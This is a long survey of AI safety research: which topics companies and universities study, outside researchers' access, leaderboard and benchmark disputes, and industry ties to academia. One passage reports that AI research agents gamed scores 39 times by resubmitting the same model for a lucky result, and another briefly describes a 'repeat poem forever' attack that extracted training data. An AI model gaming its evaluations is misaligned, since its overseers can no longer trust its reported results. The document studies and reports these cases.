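Some figures differ between the text and the tables. The number of university papers on medicine, for example, is 57 in the text and 53 in the table. Safety's share of company output is 16% in the text but closer to 17% when calculated from the adjusted totals. These differences are too small to change the comparison.

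### What three frontier labs published

An earlier study, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), also found that research was concentrated on a few topics. It covers 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 and that could help developers avoid large-scale accidents or misuse. This criterion excludes most work on bias. People, rather than an AI model, did most of the sorting. The two studies are not fully independent, because Strauss and colleagues reused some of these data.

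| Area | What researchers try to do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, even of answers that are hard to judge | 31 |
| Interpretability | Work out what happens inside a model | 19 |
| Robustness | Prevent failures on unusual inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking | Detect and reduce attempts to gain power | 3 |
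| Honesty | Make models report their beliefs accurately | 3 |
| Safety by design | Build systems with provable limits | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Model organisms | Create models with a known fault, such as deceptiveness, to study it | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Control | Keep a model safe even if it has bad aims | 0 |

Delaney and colleagues then asked whether research in each area would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. They expected model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design to remain neglected unless governments, charities or universities paid for them. For example, a company that deliberately builds a deceptive model may alarm the public, and it is hard to assign blame when several companies' systems cause an accident together.

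Incentives do not fully determine what companies study, since Anthropic's researchers pioneered model organisms despite them. The count of zero papers on multi-agent safety is misleading because DeepMind had a team studying how AI systems interact. Its papers did not meet the search criteria, in some cases because the first author worked elsewhere or the title lacked the right keywords.

### Newer counts, and what "safety" includes

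Safety research has grown quickly since those samples ended. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used AI models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 (6.4%). Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7%, and safety papers overtook them in 2025.

Academics probably took part in most of this growth, although Silva and Oduro did not separate companies from universities. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) identified the affiliations behind 28,370 AI preprints from 2025. Academics alone wrote 65% of them, mixed teams 26% and company staff alone 9%. These figures cover all AI research and exclude another 16,462 preprints whose affiliations were unknown.

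The size of the field depends on how it is defined. Silva and Oduro counted only work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) used a broader keyword search and found more than 2,000 safety papers at a similar set of conferences in 2025, about 12% of the total.

An older academic tradition uses the word "safety" more broadly still. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as images so distorted that a network misidentifies them. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour and included the few papers on existential risk. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see this work as continuing safety engineering in fields like aviation. They worry that equating safety with preventing extinction drives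 away researchers who doubt that AI could cause it.

The review's search terms partly explain its result, because "robust" was one of the three main safety terms and a search for it will find many papers about noise. The search also ended in November 2023, before most of the recent growth. But the review shows that an academic can spend a career on AI safety without having an opinion about superintelligence.

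In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), the same two researchers later examined how far ethics and safety specialists engage with each other. They had an AI model score 3,536 papers and placed 95.4% in a category they call disengagement. A paper on a fairness algorithm falls into this category if it never mentions alignment, so the label doesn't necessarily imply hostility. Only 32 papers tried to discredit the other field. The two fields also shared several concerns, including transparency and weak governance.

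This separation can hide problems that concern both safety and ethics. Silva and Oduro cite papers showing that filters for toxic language, a common safety measure, can harm speakers of African American English. The papers present this as an ethics problem. Of the 2,182 safety papers from all six years, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. These counts are low partly because Silva and Oduro defined most research on bias as ethics, so they also checked the wording of all 254 papers that focused on race. Only three described racial harm as a safety problem.

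The divide between ethics and safety research is not a divide between universities and companies. Kasirzadeh, for example, lists affiliations with both Carnegie Mellon and Google DeepMind.

### Uses and harms that few papers cover

Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for words linked to eight sensitive subjects, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers contained any of these words.

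After adjustment for authorship, the universities published 53 papers on medicine and the companies published nine. On accuracy, which covers invented facts and coding errors, the universities published 28 and the companies 24. As a share of total output, the companies published twice as much as the universities on accuracy, but less than half as much on medicine. Only 22 papers from both sectors combined dealt with persuasion, flattery and similar effects on behaviour, and none covered addiction or people forming relationships with chatbots.

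Keyword searches miss relevant papers and include irrelevant ones. A paper about patients did not count as medical unless it mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance. A paper on summarising financial news counted as finance even if it had nothing to do with harm, and only 18% of the finance papers were safety research. The search found five papers on copyright, while Silva and Oduro found 190 on copyright, consent and the origin of data in their much larger sample. Copyright may therefore be less neglected than Strauss and colleagues suggest.

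Chalkidis and Søgaard looked in particular for mentions of addiction to AI and of deskilling, the loss of a skill through relying on AI to do the work. They searched the technical documents of seven American and Chinese model developers from 2022 to 2025, and papers from leading conferences. The companies wrote about discrimination and harmful content from the start, but hardly about deskilling or addiction. Of about 18,000 conference papers in 2025, ten dealt with any threat to users' thinking or mental health. The researchers found no conference papers on deskilling and two on addiction.

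Researchers have studied these harms elsewhere. Budzyń and colleagues reported in a Lancet journal in 2025 that doctors became worse at examining the bowel after getting used to AI help. The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users for four weeks and found that those who used it longer were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, although lonely people may also use it more. Chalkidis and Søgaard acknowledge that much of this evidence comes from narrow groups and self-reports. Their figures are better evidence that AI specialists neglect these harms than that universities as a whole do, since doctors and psychologists seldom publish at AI conferences.

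### What specialists would fund

Paper counts do not reveal whether researchers think the neglected subjects deserve more work. For *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), 53 specialists from universities, companies and non-profits rated parts of a list of 105 technical research areas. They scored each area from 1 to 5 for importance and for tractability, meaning whether $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues then calculated

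promise = average importance × average tractability

Predicting which abilities will emerge as models grow ranked first, scoring 21.25 out of 25. Tests of whether models can help with weapons of mass destruction came second, and tests for deception came third. Six of the top ten areas involved better tests for dangerous abilities. Research on interactions between AI systems also ranked highly, although Delaney and colleagues had found no company papers specifically about it.

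The exact order means little because only three people rated the importance of the top-ranked area. All three gave it 5. If one had given it 4, its score would have been 19.8 and it would have dropped to third. The result for the fourth-ranked area, monitoring AI agents, is more reliable because nine people rated it.

The survey can't show whether bias or deskilling deserves more attention than dangerous abilities, because it left social research off the list and defined importance as reducing the risk of harm that kills more than 100 people or costs more than $10 billion. The published summary also combines responses across sectors, so it doesn't show whether academics and company staff ranked the areas differently.

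Few conference papers cover the specialists' favourite topics. Silva and Oduro classified only 11 of the 2,182 safety papers in their sample as tests for dangerous abilities and 14 as work on scheming and deception. These counts understate the amount of this work, because frontier labs publish many such tests in system cards.

### Why the work divides this way

Companies tend to choose safety research that is also commercially useful. Training with human feedback began as a safety technique but also made chatbots much more helpful, and research on it accounts for 39% of Delaney and colleagues' sample. Research that stops models from inventing facts also improves the product. Interpretability fits this pattern less well. It made up almost a quarter of the labs' papers, but customers do not directly benefit from a better understanding of a model's internal workings.

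Legal risk gives companies a reason to avoid researching some subjects. Delaney and colleagues point out that a court may be more likely to find a company negligent if its own research had revealed the danger. But academics, who are not liable for a chatbot's mistakes, have also published little on most of the high-stakes uses.

Lack of access to usage records is a more likely reason that academics do little research on real use. Only the company has records of how millions of people use its model and where it fails. Access to chips matters less, since much of this work needs few of them. Companies neglect the same subjects even though they hold the records, so the gap may have different causes in the two sectors.

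Strauss and colleagues also blame beliefs about catastrophe, which they say led the labs, and later some universities, to treat the model itself as the source of danger. But control, scheming, dangerous abilities and biological risks together account for 1.3% of Silva and Oduro's safety papers, a smaller share than one would expect if such beliefs determined the choice of topics. Fear of catastrophe may influence whether people enter safety research more than what they study there. Someone who expects a disaster could reasonably work on interpretability to prevent it.

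The two sectors may share so many gaps because of what reviewers reward. About 94% of the conference safety papers used automated scores, while 1.1% studied people and 0.8% used evidence from systems in real use. A researcher can run a benchmark in a day, but may need months to learn how a chatbot affects its users. Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that pressure to publish draws academics to problems where progress is likely, and that academics also follow the companies' agenda because companies have the money and the models. They present these explanations as opinion and have not tested them.

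Regulation could have the opposite effect. Chalkidis and Søgaard think companies prioritize discrimination and illegal content partly because laws already cover them. The companies published few papers on bias but discussed it regularly in their technical documents, which suggests they do some of this work without publishing it as research.

### When AI agents do the safety research

AI agents can now do some of the most common kinds of safety research. *A3*, a March 2026 paper by Zhang, Sleight and Benton, described an agent that reduced failures such as flattery and political bias with little human help. In another experiment that year, nine agents closed 97% of the performance gap between their methods and training on correct answers. The work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, according to Anthropic.

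The broadest test came in August, in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). Chen, a research fellow, and Kirchner worked at Anthropic, and Wen worked at Berkeley. The researchers gave AI agents ten problems, including deception, social bias and privacy violations. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open-weight model. Each attempt took about 30 minutes on one H200 chip. The agents shared their results and continued for up to 48 hours.

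The team measured how far each method closed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one:

fraction closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

If a model goes from 0.60 to 0.70, the method has closed a quarter of the gap to 1.0. The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once, and the team combined the fractions of the gap closed using a geometric mean (multiply the n fractions together and take the nth root). A method that left any benchmark unchanged therefore scored zero, even if it improved the others. The team rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

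For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the problems, with up to eight hours to develop each one. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was unequal. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing how they performed, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per problem and kept the best. Picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates how good the winning method is. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by random error, the highest score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Luck cannot explain the whole result, because the agents' top methods also improved the models on a benchmark the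 agents had never seen.

The methods reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. In two runs on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap. Chen and colleagues also caught 39 cases of agents cheating among 1,601 methods. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

### Work that universities can still lead

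These results threaten a common type of academic paper, one that proposes a new training method and shows that it raises a benchmark score. Agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the team paid its human researchers $150 an hour. Universities can use agents too, since Anthropic has released the software. Many university groups could afford to run five agents for 48 hours, at about $960 plus the use of the chips, but they would still depend on a company for the model that runs the agents.

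Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people then refine the best methods. Universities are well suited to choosing and building the benchmarks. Agents need a score to optimize, and nobody has a good benchmark for a harm that researchers have only just noticed. Deciding what counts as deskilling, and how to measure it, requires knowledge of medicine, teaching or psychology that universities have and AI labs often lack. It may also take months to find out whether people are losing a skill, and agents can't shorten that time.

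People may also keep an advantage in choosing research directions, though the evidence is mixed. Human ideas did not help the agents on Chen and colleagues' well-defined problems. On open-ended research, however, models did poorly at judging safety proposals in the TASTE benchmark, and *IdeaTaste* (2026) found weaknesses in the proposals they write. That study had six models write more than 90,000 proposals using only research available by 2025, then compared them with papers people published in 2026. Experts who did not know which were which rated the AI proposals lower, especially on their chances of success. The models could identify the subjects a field was working on but rarely found the specific approaches its researchers later used.

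Some of the most useful work will stay with the labs because it requires unreleased models. In an experiment that only Anthropic could have run, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full training. The team does not know whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

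## Can outside researchers check companies' claims independently?

To check a company's claims about its own product, outside researchers need access to the product and independence from the company, and they can have one without the other. In 2020 Meta let academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the US presidential election. In one, they changed how Facebook ordered users' feeds and found no detectable effect on political attitudes. According to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, other researchers later argued that the result was probably due to changes Facebook made to its algorithm during the study. The original team accepted that a different change might have given different results, but stood by its findings.

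Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content. Meta also had to approve every experimental design. The academics had far better access than most outsiders get, but Meta controlled what they were measuring. The project's independent observer called this "independence by permission". A professor with no ties to a company has more independence but may be able to test only what any customer can.

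### What outsiders can test

Anyone who pays for a public interface can send a model questions and record its answers, and this access has been enough for some important findings. Buolamwini and Gebru measured the errors of commercial face-analysis programs this way. In 2023 a team from Google DeepMind and several universities asked ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever, and it eventually began to print passages from its training data. The team extracted more than 10,000 such passages with about $200 of queries.

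Rare failures are much harder to find through an interface. If a model fails in a fraction r of conversations, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n attempts is

1 − (1 − r)^n

If a model fails in a particular way once in 10,000 conversations, a researcher who sends it 1,000 prompts has about a 10% chance of seeing the failure and would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance. A company whose model has 100 million conversations a day would have about 10,000 examples in each day's usage logs, which record what people ask and what the model answers.

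| Access | What outsiders can do | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Count errors, compare answers to different groups of users, try to defeat safeguards | Whether the company trained on the test questions or changed the model between tests |
| Model weights | Repeat a test on an unchanged model, study its internal workings, train it further | What the training data contained and how people use the model |
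| Usage logs | Measure how often failures happen in real use, and to whom | What users do after the conversation ends |

Companies rarely share logs of users' conversations, partly because they contain private information. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, found a partial substitute by offering people free use of ChatGPT if they agreed to share their conversations. It collected about a million. But people who know that researchers will read their messages may avoid the subjects that matter most, such as their health or loneliness.

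### Legal protection and flaw reports

Testing a safeguard means trying to break it, which companies' terms of use usually forbid. A company can respond by closing the researcher's account or threatening to sue. Facebook threatened legal action against New York University researchers who were collecting political advertisements from volunteers' feeds, and disabled the researchers' accounts in 2021. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, after the group reported a rise in hate speech on the platform. A judge dismissed the case in 2024.

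In March 2024 Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer a "safe harbour" to outside testers. A company would promise not to sue people, or suspend their accounts, for testing its models in good faith and responsibly reporting what they find. An independent body could decide who qualifies. More than 100 researchers signed a letter in support. That October the US Copyright Office declined to exempt such testing from the law against breaking digital locks. It reasoned that the testers' difficulties came mostly from the companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption would not change.

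Researchers who find a flaw also need somewhere to report it. Software companies have long had channels for reporting security bugs, but a biased answer or a leak of training data may not count as a security bug. In 2025 Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard report form, programmes that accept all kinds of AI flaws, and a central office to pass each report to every affected developer. Sharing reports matters because a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards often works on other companies' models.

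The European Union has gone furthest towards a safe harbour. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits companies that sign it to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with few safeguards. These companies must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. The code covers only the most serious risks, and companies choose the evaluators. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed while Meta refused.

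In the United States, outside researchers' access still depends mostly on the companies' goodwill. California's SB 53 does not require an outside audit. The UK and US governments test some models before release under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's embedded assessments, announced in November 2026, involve four organisations, none of them a university. Even METR, which saw confidential evidence about the pace of research at Anthropic, could not publish most of what it found informative. A professor without such an arrangement can apply for free credits to test models through the public interface, but cannot see training data or logs.

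### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Much of what the public knows about rival models comes from benchmarks, and companies can influence these too. Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as an academic project. A user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, on a scale where model A, with score R_A, should beat model B, with score R_B, with probability

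1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 11 points about 52%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues examined two million of these contests, covering 243 models. They found that some companies tested many private versions of a model and published only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. They found no private tests by academic labs in those months.

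Choosing the best of many scores rewards luck. To demonstrate this, the team entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points (a standard error of about ten). The highest of 27 scores for identical models would on average be about two standard errors, or 20 points, too high. A 20-point lead corresponds to a 53% chance of winning, compared with 50% for equally rated models.

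LMArena's operators replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They said the two copies' scores differed by no more than ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but *The Leaderboard Illusion* argues that companies can exploit this noise. The operators also objected that a simulation putting the benefit of private testing at 100 points or more used an arbitrary spread between versions. The paper gives the simulated gain as about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

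The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. New votes remove the effect of luck, but not real differences between versions. When Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, the scores were 38 points apart. LMArena thinks it is good if testing helps a company find its best model. That is reasonable if the company then releases the same model, but in April 2025 an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick came second on the leaderboard, while the version Meta had released came 32nd.

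The two sides disagree less than they appear to about open models' share of the data. LMArena accused the paper of giving this share as 8.8% when it was really 40.9%. But the paper's figure of about 9% covers only fully open-source models, and it lists another 29.7% for models with open weights. The total of 38.6% is close to LMArena's figure. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data. That data could be valuable, since training on Arena data raised a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a related test called ArenaHard. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the gain might not carry over to human voters.

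Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked for Cohere, which sells language models and had entered several in the Arena, and they acknowledged this. The others included Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and Sanmi Koyejo, who later went to Meta. A few months after the dispute, LMArena began selling evaluations to businesses and AI labs, so some of the companies it ranks are now its customers.

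The critics won some changes. Under the rules in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 2026, Arena marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, and promises a public list of retired models. Companies may still test several versions and receive the results privately, although Singh and colleagues had wanted Arena to publish every score. Willison likewise thought Arena's first reply ignored how hidden scores encourage companies to game the system.

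### OpenAI's stake in FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. The following month, OpenAI said that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them. The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Fortune (2025) reported a contractor's complaint on LessWrong that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director and the lead author of the study of the compute divide, apologised.

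Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out Epoch's terms with OpenAI. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see the questions and answers, except for the answers to 50 problems that Epoch was still preparing. Epoch needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, but it could have told the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Epoch was free to test any company's models and publish the results.

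OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems, and nobody has shown that it broke the promise. A company can also benefit without training on them, for instance by using the benchmark to choose between several versions of a model. The 50 problems with secret answers offer some protection, but they are few. Suppose a model scores 25% on the 250 problems OpenAI can see and 15% on the other 50. The standard error of that gap is

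√(0.25 × 0.75/250 + 0.15 × 0.85/50) ≈ 0.057

The gap of ten points is less than twice its standard error, so chance could explain it.

In June 2026 Epoch AI released an update to the benchmark that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. These errors were unrelated to the sponsor. Epoch AI now states on the benchmark's page that OpenAI funded the work and has exclusive access to part of it.

### Apple's puzzles

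Companies can produce sceptical research too, and sceptical tests can also be faulty. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers at Apple compared reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, with similar models that do not. They used four kinds of puzzle, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The ordinary models did as well or better on easy puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both failed completely on the hardest.

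Many readers took this as proof that the models could not really reason. Alex Lawsen soon replied with *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), crediting Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. The paper argued that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so no model could have passed, and that models had failed some puzzles because the answers were too long to write out.

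The first objection is sound, but the second explains only part of the result. A Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. If each move takes ten tokens, 13 disks need about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that Apple allowed. Ten disks need only about 10,000 tokens, yet models were already failing at that size. Lawsen's reply also contained errors, and he later described it as a joke that had gone viral.

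Neither Apple's team nor its critics needed special access to the models: the team tested them without it, and the critics could find the faults because the puzzles were public. Apple lagged behind its rivals in language models, so one could suspect it of wanting to belittle them, but its open methods still made the argument possible. The dispute is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026, which have written proofs millions of lines long with the help of a checker.

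### Hidden ties in social media research

The best measurements of independence come from research on social media, not AI. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, studied 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from them or published with their staff. They counted only ties recent enough for the journals' rules to require disclosure, usually within three to five years.

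Of the papers, 49% had such a tie, but only 20% showed any sign of one. Among the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. Only 21% of individual authors had a tie, but a paper was counted if even one of its authors did.

Editors and reviewers also had ties. Editors with recent industry ties handled about a third of the papers that had academic editors, and no paper disclosed this. Counting authors and editors together, 194 of the 295 papers had a known tie. Reviewers are usually anonymous, but 82 had agreed to be named, and about 30% of them had ties. If each remaining paper had two reviewers with that chance, the probability of at least one tie would be

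1 − 0.70² ≈ 51%

Applying this to the other 101 papers gives a total of about 245 papers with ties, or 83%. The team's own estimate is 80%, which leaves about one paper in five independent throughout. The figure depends on whether named reviewers resemble anonymous ones.

Papers with company ties were concentrated in research on why users share misinformation, and were scarce in research on how the platforms work. A tie doesn't prove that a paper is biased. Companies may have steered researchers towards users' behaviour, or supported people who already studied it. The second possibility is a selection effect, which can change a field's conclusions even if no researcher changes their views.

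### Company money in computer science

Computer science also has close links with companies, but the available studies measure different things. *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (Wang, 2026) found that 168 of 172 leading conferences had a corporate sponsor at some point between 2000 and 2024. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These shares are minimums, because authors do not always acknowledge their funders.

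Company authors are more common than company grants. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) found that 28% of 58,687 papers on language processing had at least one author affiliated with a company. In 2024, the share was more than a third. They count every such paper as having a conflict of interest. Papers list these affiliations but not a professor's past consulting work, which the field's main professional body does not require authors to declare.

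Academics without company money may still depend on company tools. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) concludes that publishing at a top natural language processing conference without using industry models, data or other contributions is "increasingly infeasible".

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares technology companies with the tobacco industry. From 1954, when evidence linking smoking to cancer threatened their sales, tobacco companies paid for a great deal of university research. Much of it was good science on other subjects, and some looked for other causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. The funding let the companies present themselves as responsible and drew attention away from cigarettes. The Abdallas argue that technology companies' grants for AI ethics can have similar effects, even if nobody intends them.

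"The Grey Hoodie Project", a paper by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, examined the careers of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. At least 77 had received grants or awards from large technology companies. That is 52% of the professors whose funding could be established, but 29% of the total. If all the professors with unknown funding had also received money, the share would be 73%. Of the 49 professors who had published on AI ethics, 33 had known funding, and 19 of those 33 (58%) had received money from these companies. The data therefore do not establish the paper's claim that a majority of such professors are "looking to Big Tech for money".

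Academics at one conference rejected the paper as "conspiratorial", according to *The paper has been very divisive* (Williams, 2021). The Abdallas concede several weaknesses in their comparison of technology companies with tobacco companies. Most people think technology has done more good than harm, which few would say of cigarettes. Court cases exposed the tobacco companies' intentions, but no comparable documents exist for technology companies. The four universities are also unusually rich and well connected. The brothers have an effective reply to anyone who thinks funding is irrelevant, which is that Google itself has dismissed critical research by a campaign group because Oracle, a competitor, paid for it.

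### The economists who joined Google and Anthropic

The conflict between access and independence is clearest in research on AI's effect on jobs. In the spring and summer of 2026, Google hired Alexander Imas of the University of Chicago, and Anthropic hired Chad Jones of Stanford and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia. All three had published independent work on the economics of AI and are on leave from their universities.

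The case for joining is that companies hold data nobody else has. Molly Kinder, who runs an organisation that studies AI's effects on workers, told Tiku she expected the three to push their employers to release more of it, but feared the public would lose trusted experts if they could no longer speak freely. Brad Carson, a former university president, said academics who had moved to technology companies had sent him policy papers their employers would not let them publish. He did not name the companies, so outsiders cannot check the claim. Carson chairs a political group that Anthropic supports.

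Companies' chat data may be less useful than they seem from outside. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research for a time, pointed out that a worker's conversations with ChatGPT will not reveal that the worker's employer is about to replace her. To find that out, an economist would have to watch the employer reorganise its work. University economists can do this without joining an AI company, if employers give them access.

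The hiring may also affect people who stay at universities. Stephen Casper, a Harvard professor, said most of his former colleagues at MIT could imagine working for Anthropic one day, and he thinks this prospect narrows what academics study and recommend. He has promised never to work for a large technology company, but he would accept a lab's money if it came through a third party.

### Disclosure, pooled funding and required access

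Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest a simple statement or checkbox when authors submit a paper. But in the social media study, the journals already had disclosure rules and most authors with company ties did not follow them, which shows the limits of relying on authors' honesty or memory. Bak-Coleman and colleagues therefore recommend a shared database of competing interests, and penalties for authors who omit theirs. Even full disclosure leaves the ties in place, and the Abdallas would rather cut most financial links between companies and the academics who study them.

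Pooled funding would weaken the link between companies and the researchers they fund, while letting universities keep the money. Mohamed Abdalla has proposed a central body to manage industry funding for leading universities, so that no company could choose which professors it funded. He doubted it would happen, because he expected resistance from the many senior computer scientists with close ties to the industry. AI safety has had a small version since 2023, when four companies and several philanthropists put more than $10 million into a fund for outside research. A pool still depends on the companies' willingness to keep paying, unless a government makes the payments compulsory or replaces them with public money. It also doesn't give researchers access to models or logs.

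Only required access would deal with that problem. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to request data from very large online platforms and search engines, but not a general right to inspect AI models. For sensitive data, Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest secure rooms like those the US Census Bureau uses, where researchers can analyse records but not take copies. Boards with no ties to the companies would decide who gets in. This would protect privacy and independence better than Meta's election project did, but researchers would still need a way to check that the company's records were complete. Data that Meta supplied to an earlier academic project left out nearly half of the users whose political preferences it had identified, and several papers had appeared before anyone noticed.

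Bak-Coleman and colleagues would also require companies to disclose which experiments they have run on users, even if the results stay private. Medicine already has registers of clinical trials, and drug companies still run trials because regulators will not approve a new drug without trial results. AI developers generally don't need approval to release a product, so a register alone could give them a reason to study harms less.
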